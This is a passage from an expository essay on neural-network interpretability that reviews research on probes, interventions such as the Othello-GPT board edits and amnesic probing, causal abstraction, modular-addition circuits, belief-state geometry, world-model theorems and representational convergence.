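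These experiments show that tracking tense or the letter *c* did not help the networks in training, but they don't quite show that the trained networks are unaffected by these features. A network trained only on the past tense might still respond to the present tense in some accidental way, and finding out would require intervening on its states.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success. This depends on the probe, because a linear probe can miss a property that the network's later, nonlinear layers can easily use.

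### Known but not said

Probes sometimes find the right answer in a model that gives the wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They measure knowledge by ranking, since a single answer may be a lucky guess or an unlucky slip. Given a set of candidate answers and some way of scoring them,

*K* = (correct, incorrect) pairs with the correct answer scored higher / all such pairs

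One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them put the correct answer higher in 3 of the 8 pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and ranking by its probability of saying so, did this in 5 pairs. A linear probe on the model's internal states did it in all 8.

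The researchers did this for about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, drawing 1,000 answers per question from each model. They trained the probe on other questions. Its average *K* was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best method using only the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

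This probably isn't an artefact of the probe learning to recognise answers the model was likely to give. The correct answers in its training data were ones the model gave by default, so a probe that had learned only this would have ranked the never-generated answers last. A more serious concern is that the probe was trained on labelled examples and the output-based scores weren't. The paper's definition of hidden knowledge requires scores from internal states to beat *every* way of scoring answers from the outputs, and the researchers tried only three. A trained combination of those three might close some of the gap.

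A model may also know a fact but recall it only when asked in certain ways. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking at internal states. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems available only to a probe.

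Their definitions account for some of this difference. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four tests, two of which reverse the question. The passage may also contain clues that make the answer easier to guess. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a more controlled test, which supplies only the first token of the right answer and compares this with supplying equally likely first tokens of wrong answers.

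These results are better evidence of what a model has learned than the high accuracies for parts of speech. A probe can learn from its training what a correct answer looks like in the model's states. But when it ranks answers to new questions, the facts must come from the model, because the probe's training data didn't include, for example, which company makes the B58.

### Measures called "semantic information"

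Some recent measures of internal states have "semantic information" in their name. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) bases one on the squared size of vectors inside the model's attention layers. Doubling one matrix in such a layer and halving the next leaves every prediction the same but multiplies the squared size by four. Two models that behave identically can therefore have very different amounts of "semantic information", which makes the name hard to defend. The paper acknowledges that the values are meaningful only relative to a particular choice of parameters.

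Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, have a better case. They ran sentences from novels and their translations through DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. For each English sentence, they found the English sentence with the most similar internal state. They then checked how near the translations of those two sentences were to each other, by ranking all the translations by distance. For *N* sentences,

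information imbalance = 2/(*N* − 1) × average rank

With 1,001 sentences, an average rank of 50 gives a score of 0.1. A score near 0 means that neighbours in English are also neighbours in Italian, and a score near 1 means that the English states don't help predict the Italian ones. Scores were lowest in the central layers for all six languages paired with English. The method also works between different networks. DeepSeek-V3's states for image captions predicted the neighbours in DinoV2, a separately trained image network, with a score of about 0.10. The best score for predicting DeepSeek-V3's neighbours from DinoV2's states was about 0.30.

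When the researchers shuffled the translations, the score went to 1 in every layer. They take this as confirmation that meaning drives the result, but shuffling breaks every connection between a sentence and its translation, including shared names, numbers, topic and style. Two sentences about the same character in a novel could be neighbours in both languages even if they said opposite things about her. A stricter test would use pairs such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", which use the same words but differ in meaning.

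The measure also can't show what the states are about. The calendar model and its twin trained on painted pegs have identical states, so comparing them would give the best possible score. The score doesn't depend on truth either, because a false sentence can match its translation as well as a true one can. Acevedo and colleagues have good evidence that the central layers arrange sentences in a way that depends less on the language they are in. "Information that survives translation" would be a more accurate name for what they measured.

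## Interventions: what the model uses

A probe can accurately read a property that the network doesn't use. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the internal state and look at the output. Damaging almost any part of a network changes its output somehow, so the useful tests are those in which researchers predict the specific new output, such as Tuesday instead of Monday when they change a 1 to a 2 in the remainder model.

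### Othello-GPT

The best-known case involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show the current colour of the disc on a given square.

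Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of moves, written as tokens such as "E6", without the rules, the shape of the board or the colours of the discs. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model hadn't simply memorised the games.

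They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, against about 25% on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they edited it:

1. Give the network part of a game, then choose a square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
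2. Adjust the internal state at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe reads the new board.
3. Run the next layer, adjust its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
4. Compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

The adjustment must be repeated because later layers still receive information about the original board from earlier moves. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour after a single adjustment.

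If the edited board has *N* legal moves, the score is the number of illegal moves among the network's top *N* predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 boards, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so memorized positions don't explain the result.

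Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had done badly because Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Suppose one direction in the internal state is positive for "mine" and negative for "theirs". "Mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered moves. A probe for black would have to reverse the direction's sign every turn, which a fixed weighted sum can't do. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

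Editing then took only one addition per layer:

new state = old state + α × direction

The probe gives the direction, and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

These edits could easily have failed. The probes learned only to identify the state of the board, so their training didn't ensure that edits along their directions would produce the right moves. Li and colleagues did, however, choose the starting layer that worked best. The edited predictions also had to match a particular set of squares, not just one of two answers.

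### A board model or many local rules?

Successful edits show that Othello-GPT uses information about the board, but not how it gets that information or whether it always relies on it. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first got the whole board right and which first got the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network probably uses more than one method.

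Other researchers have found neurons that follow local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early-layer neuron, found in a previous study, that helps mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This is only a rule of thumb, because the neuron doesn't check whether the discs were really trapped.

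Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron, based on the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. To test the rules, the researchers switched off the neurons that should respond when a certain line of discs makes a square legal. They compared positions where that line made the square legal (the target positions) with positions where a different line did. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the target positions and 0.8% of the others. The average fall in probability was only twice as large in the target positions, and most target moves kept much of their probability. Singh and colleagues infer that the network also has other mechanisms.

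The rules in layer 5 depend on a board model, because a rule such as "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" can work only if earlier layers have already determined who owns those squares. The rules of thumb in the early layers are a more serious challenge to the idea of a board model, because they suggest that the network assembles its board from many special cases. Even so, a board that is right for more than 99% of squares carries the same information however the network arrived at it. The network may lack a general procedure for flipping discs, just as the weekday table lacks a procedure for dividing by 7.

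Recent work hasn't removed this ambiguity. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and consider this much stronger evidence for a world model. But this accuracy measures what the models' states contain, not how the models compute or use it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the Othello probes with move summaries that ignore disc flips, since a probe might do fairly well just by detecting who played on each square. It concludes that the case for a world model is strongest with the "mine or theirs" encoding. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) scores Othello-type models separately on how well probes decode the state and how well editing that state works.

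The evidence fits a mixture of superficial statistics and a continuously maintained internal board better than it fits either one alone. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the two as alternatives, but Li and colleagues write in their 2025 paper on world models that a network can have a world model that only partly explains its behaviour.

### Removing a property

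In ordinary language, it is often hard to say exactly what a model should output after an edit. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, avoid this problem by removing a property from the internal states and measuring how much worse the model predicts words. They train a linear probe for the property, then delete the directions it relies on. For a single direction *w* of length 1, the new state is

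*h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

They train another probe on what remains and repeat the process until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

The table gives their results for BERT's 768-dimensional final states. BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time before any removal, because the word was visible in the input.

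| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
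| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but unused at this point in the network. Probes could detect them well, but removing them did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point.

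The results for parts of speech are good evidence that the model uses them, because removing random directions did much less damage. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, although Elazar and colleagues conclude that these matter too. Removing them took out 738 of the state's 768 directions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. When the researchers supplied the grammatical relations again and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the procedure had evidently also removed other information.

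Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction. But the loss in word-prediction accuracy also exactly follows the number of directions removed. If we rank the properties by how much more harm their removal did than random removal, the rank correlation with probe accuracy is about 0.6. Six properties are too few for either correlation to be strong evidence. The phrase-boundary result alone shows that a high probe score doesn't establish that the model uses a property.

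A removal that doesn't harm performance can also mislead, because the method deletes only what a linear probe can find. For example, removing the linear traces of black versus white from Othello-GPT could leave its "mine or theirs" directions intact, so the network would still use the discs' ownership. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removal tests whether the information matters to the behaviour, while swapping it between inputs tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

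### Matching a network to an algorithm

An interchange intervention runs a network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and lets the second run finish. The swaps of months in Llama-3.1-8B were interchange interventions. Researchers can use many such swaps to test whether a network follows a whole algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Given a pair of squares and a pair of circles, it answers "yes". If we replace its result for the second pair with the result it gets when that pair is a circle and a star, it answers "no".

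Suppose we make the corresponding swaps in a network. If the network's answers always change as the algorithm's do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means it leaves out most of the network's detail but still correctly predicts what these interventions will do.

It is hard to find the part of the network that corresponds to each step of the algorithm, because a result is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a mapping that gives the internal state new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, then convert the state back. Training adjusts the mapping until the swaps give the algorithm's answers, and the mapping is scored by the share of new swaps that give the right answer. For the task with pairs, Geiger and colleagues report that no set of neurons matched the algorithm directly, but that rotating the coordinates was enough to produce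 a match.

### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test cannot show which algorithm a network uses if the mapping can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs always give different states, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

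The reason is roughly that a swap mixes coordinates from two inputs, and usually no single input produces that mixture. An unrestricted mapping can convert the mixture into any state, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, in which case the mapping itself has performed the algorithm's computation.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. With neural networks as mappings, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly, even when the models' parameters were random. The random models couldn't do the task, so this result extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

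Linear mappings gave more sensible results. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, their score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But choosing linear mappings assumes that the network encodes the relevant information linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. Choosing a probe raises the same problem.

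One reply is to test the mapping on inputs very different from those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, their powerful mapping failed on the new names. A mapping that had found the network's own record of word order should have worked for any names. This test is useful, but passing it doesn't prove that a mapping is genuine.

Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted match implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because it lets a researcher control the network, but they deny that every such match explains anything. A good explanation, they argue, should predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived mapping probably won't. They cite a study in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in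 Turkish lira instead of dollars. This standard is sensible, but it means that the swaps alone can't show that a match explains the network.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a linear mapping on the model Pythia-1B as if English used "is" for men and "are" for women. Copying the subject's gender between sentences then shifted the verb between singular and plural. The mapping had combined two unrelated directions, one along which sentences about men and women differ and one that changes the verb.

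They found a less obvious case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11, so a 1 carries to the tens. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81, and the trained mapping could make such changes. But deleting the two directions the mapping used reduced accuracy on ordinary addition only to 98.8%. The model apparently didn't need them for addition, though models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

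Interventions can also create states that the network never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius *r* around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, at a distance of *r*√2 from zero. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate pathways that play no part in normal operation. Adding a penalty when training the mapping kept the edited states closer to natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter language model, without reducing the score. Grant and colleagues describe this as an initial step.

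The Othello edits stand up fairly well to these objections. Their directions came from probes trained to predict the board state, whereas the mappings in both of Sutter's papers were trained to produce the desired answers. The edits may well have pushed the model's states outside their natural range. But to explain the results, a pathway that was inactive in normal play would have had to pick out the legal moves on a thousand different edited boards, which seems unlikely.

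### From use to meaning

There is good evidence that Othello-GPT's internal states carry information about who owns each square, and that later layers use it to predict legal moves. It is reasonable to call these states representations of the board. Editing these states also seems to produce errors, because the edited network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game.

The intervention alone can't determine whether these are really errors. Geiger and colleagues point out that a network that follows an algorithm imperfectly also perfectly follows a more complicated algorithm with the network's mistakes built in. The network never gets an intermediate step wrong by the standard of the complicated algorithm. To say that it misrepresents something, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, perhaps because it fits the task that training selected. This is the disjunction problem again,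 which swapping states doesn't solve.

What the representation is about is also open, as it was with the calendar and the painted pegs. A network trained on a panel of lamps that change colour by the rules of Othello could be identical to Othello-GPT. Geiger and colleagues assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have meaning, and ask how the states between them acquire theirs. If we assume that the token "E6" is about a square on an Othello board, edits can help show that a certain direction is about who owns that square, but they can't show that the token is about a square rather than a lamp.

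## Does good prediction fix the internal representation?

Good prediction doesn't always come with the internal structure we would expect. Othello-GPT came to represent the board by learning to predict moves, but the orbit network predicted accurately and still gave nonsensical forces. Some pairs of networks give the same answers while apparently working differently inside. But several theorems and experiments suggest that prediction forces some structure on a model that has to do well in enough different situations.

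### Adding on a clock face

On a clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way on a clock with 59 hours. The networks usually arranged the numbers around circles. On a twelve-hour circle, the number *t* sits at an angle of 30° × *t*, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The coordinates of each number are the cosine and sine of its angle, so 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1).

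The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. A network that has only the coordinates can add angles by multiplying:

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The average of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which is inside the circle at an angle of 15°. The average of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is at 195°, directly opposite. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its average on this same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which pair of opposite pizza slices the average falls in. That takes absolute values, which the network's ordinary units can compute easily, rather than multiplication.

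Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. The networks mostly avoided this problem by using several circles with different spacings, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

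Fully trained clock and pizza networks can both get every sum right. There are only 59 × 59 possible inputs, so there is no equivalent of day 400 to test them on. But their confidence differs, because the clock's score for the right answer doesn't depend on how far apart the two numbers are, while the pizza's is multiplied by |cos(half the angle between them)|, which is 0.26 for 10 + 3. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza's dependence on distance in a network with fixed attention, which gives every input the same weight, and much less of it in one with ordinary learned attention. They concluded that small changes to a network can lead it to a qualitatively different algorithm.

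*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 + 3 = 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 or by 4, and 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 that does both. This works for 12 because 12 is 3 × 4, but 59 is prime and can't be factored this way. Instead, each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle, and the groups from several circles overlap at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues accept that the detailed circuits can differ, just as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

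Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the clock doesn't occur naturally in practice. They examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the same disc-shaped arrangement in the first layer of neurons after attention. They also prove that the clock can't occur there, but the proof assumes that each neuron adds two waves, one depending on each input number. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because the clock needs products of the two waves. Neurons in hundreds of trained networks fit this description closely, which is better evidence than the proof. But the two published networks differed greatly in how much their confidence depended on the distance between the numbers, so later steps may differ.

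Whether these networks have one mechanism or two therefore depends partly on how much detail we want. The abstract algorithm is enough to explain how they get the right sums, but predicting the effect of editing a particular neuron requires knowing how each network implements that algorithm.

### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme contrast in networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as input, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input.

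One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website that showed users 15 images at a time. Users picked the ones they liked, and the program made the next generation by randomly changing the networks that produced them. One line of descent led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same architecture, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two images look identical.

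Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, they are a patchwork with no clear symmetry until the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while such changes in the trained network distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because separate parts of the network handle the same regularity, and "entangled", because changing one feature disturbs others.

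The trained network still looked disorganised when Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of neurons and changed weights in random directions rather than one at a time. They therefore think it unlikely that the network would look just as tidy if it were analysed in units other than single neurons. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general situation as two representations that are equivalent on observed data but disagree under intervention.

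No test of the outputs could distinguish these networks, because the outputs match at every pixel. However, the two networks didn't face the same task. Picbreeder's users kept choosing among variations, so a line of descent was more likely to continue if random changes to it produced interesting pictures. In effect, they selected the bred network for a whole family of pictures, whereas gradient descent had to match only one. Counting the bits each network needs to learn something new could reveal the difference. If Kumar and colleagues are right, the bred network should need fewer bits to learn a skull with a wider mouth.

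Kumar and colleagues suspect that the representations in large language models are fractured too, but their evidence is weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and they say that such failures are harder to find in newer models. The error also doesn't show that GPT-3 had separate methods of adding, because the words for animals might have interfered with a single shared method.

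### Keeping track of a hidden state

The case that prediction forces structure on a model's internal representation is clearest when researchers know exactly how the data was generated. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce a token at each move. Its simplest example repeats a 0, a 1 and a digit chosen at random from 0 and 1. An observer who starts in the middle of the sequence doesn't at first know which of the three is due next.

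Suppose the observer gives each possibility a probability of 1/3 and then sees a 1. The fixed 0 can't have produced it, the fixed 1 would always produce it, and the random digit would produce it half the time. It was therefore the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the random digit with probability 1/3. So the random digit is due next with probability 2/3, and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. In general,

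new belief in state *j* ∝ Σ (old belief in state *i*) × (probability that *i* produces this token and moves to *j*)

where the sum covers all states *i*. The table gives the results for a few short sequences.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 due | Fixed 1 due | Random digit due | Chance the next digit is 0 | Chance the digit after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
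| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the odds for the digit after that differ between the two cases. An observer must therefore distinguish them to predict the whole future, but not to predict only the next digit. Each belief is a set of three probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues called the arrangement of these points the belief state geometry and predicted that trained transformers would contain a copy of it.

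They tested this on a process called Mess3, for which beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal in the triangle. Using linear regression, they found the same fractal in the 64-dimensional internal states of a transformer trained on the process. It emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, and the fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

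In Mess3, though, next-token probabilities are arranged much like the beliefs, so a network that tracked only those probabilities would look similar. The two can be told apart in a second process, which produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's states matched distances between beliefs much better than distances between next-token predictions (an *R*² of 0.95 against 0.31). The researchers had to combine all the layers to find this geometry, since the last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token.

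This result is good evidence that training on the next token can produce information about the more distant future. But the method is a form of probing, so it doesn't show that the network uses the beliefs. The theory is also about an ideal predictor. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it could work out what it needs afresh each time instead of storing a belief. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found that the attention mechanism changes the ideal updates, so the geometry depends on the architecture as well as the data. (A "belief" here is just a set of probabilities, and doesn't have to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.)

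It is less clear whether language models do this with ordinary text, where nobody knows the true hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question for properties such as a word's grammatical role. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) partly addresses this by hiding an eight-state variable in realistic text. A linear map recovered a noisy version of the ideal observer's beliefs from a model trained on this text. The map did poorly on a model trained without the planted variable, although it still guessed the current state more often than chance.

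### Agents with many goals

A different argument starts from what an agent can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve enough goals must have learned a model of its environment. By a world model they mean the probabilities of moving from each state to every other state after each action. The theorem makes four assumptions:

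- The environment has a finite number of states, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the full state, and its history and goal determine which of at least two actions it takes.
- Its goals include sequences of up to *n* steps, and choices between such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

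Someone who knows only which actions the agent chooses can then estimate each probability *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if *P* is 0.7, the goals have up to 101 steps, and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.07.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent must commit to one of two outcomes: the door will open at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or it will open more than *k* times. An optimal agent chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 69 and "at most *k*" from 70 onwards, so the point where it switches reveals the probability. A less competent agent may switch slightly too early or too late, but not far from 70, because the wrong choice there would nearly always fail.

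The theorem depends on the range of goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at single-step goals without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the failures of the orbit network, which trained on only one task. But agents don't seem to need to be competent at every goal. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The model became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

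The word "contain" in the paper's title can suggest more than the theorem proves. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, and we could extract the probabilities from it, even though the table never calculates with a probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model, for planning or anything else. The theorem does rule out a widely competent agent whose behaviour carries no information about how its environment works.

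They also question whether interventions can establish that an agent has a world model. They think this reasoning risks being circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to edits of its internal model comes close to assuming that it has one. But researchers can edit a network without assuming that it will adapt, and the edits to Othello-GPT could have failed.

Two later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see everything, although the estimates are less accurate for random choices. It also describes an exception in which every state looks the same to the agent. The best behaviour may then not depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs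 well on average over a range of tasks. Nayebi proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs a memory resembling the beliefs in the hidden Markov example.

### Do good models become alike?

If predicting the world well requires a particular internal structure, different models should resemble each other more as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) reports that the internal states of vision models and language models become more alike as the models become more capable, and proposes that both are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

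To compare two networks whose states have different dimensions, researchers can look at neighbours. They give a vision model a set of photographs and a language model the captions. For each photograph, they find the *k* photographs with the most similar states, do the same for its caption, and count how many neighbours the two lists share:

score = average of (shared neighbours / *k*)

With 1,000 photographs and *k* = 10, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Other measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items.

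Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that those other measures tend to give bigger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. This happens partly because states with more dimensions match better by chance when there are few items, and partly because researchers usually report only the most similar pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best pair will look better even if all the similarity is due to chance. They corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which photograph and repeating the whole comparison. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence on the global measures disappeared. The networks still had similar near neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours didn't match.

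You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixed up two differences. The measures differed in scale, but the local one also used only *which* items were related, while the global ones used *how closely* they were related too. The researchers designed a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each network, it links all the items using the shortest possible total length of links, then counts how many links the two networks share. Agreement on this measure also tended to grow with the models' capability. When the researchers required the distances to match as well, the trend weakened at both scales. Models therefore seem to be converging on which things are alike, but much less on how alike they are.

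The trend also depends on the data. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, but that a vision model and a language model are still much less alike than two models of the same type. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies a family of models that learn to predict one view of something from another. It shows that models trained on two kinds of data should reach the same solution, apart from a rotation, if both kinds show the same world and the pairs of views used in training are related in the same way in both. A language model trained on text alone doesn't meet these conditions, which may be why the match is only partial.

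Even if two models' representations had exactly the same nearest neighbours, the models could still use different mechanisms. Zhong and colleagues' two networks, for example, both placed the numbers on circles, so their input representations could look alike even if they added the numbers differently. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) points out that most evidence for convergence is coarse-grained, and that the hard cases are where small differences in meaning matter.

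All these arguments depend on what the model has to do and how well it has to do it.

| Argument | Tasks | Required performance | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief states (Shai and colleagues) | Predicting the tokens of one process | Optimal, in the theory | Beliefs about the hidden state should be readable |
| World models (Richens and colleagues) | Many goals with several steps | A fixed share of the best possible | Probabilities are recoverable from behaviour |
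| Convergence (*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*) | Different tasks on data from a shared world | Increasing capability | Representations become more alike |
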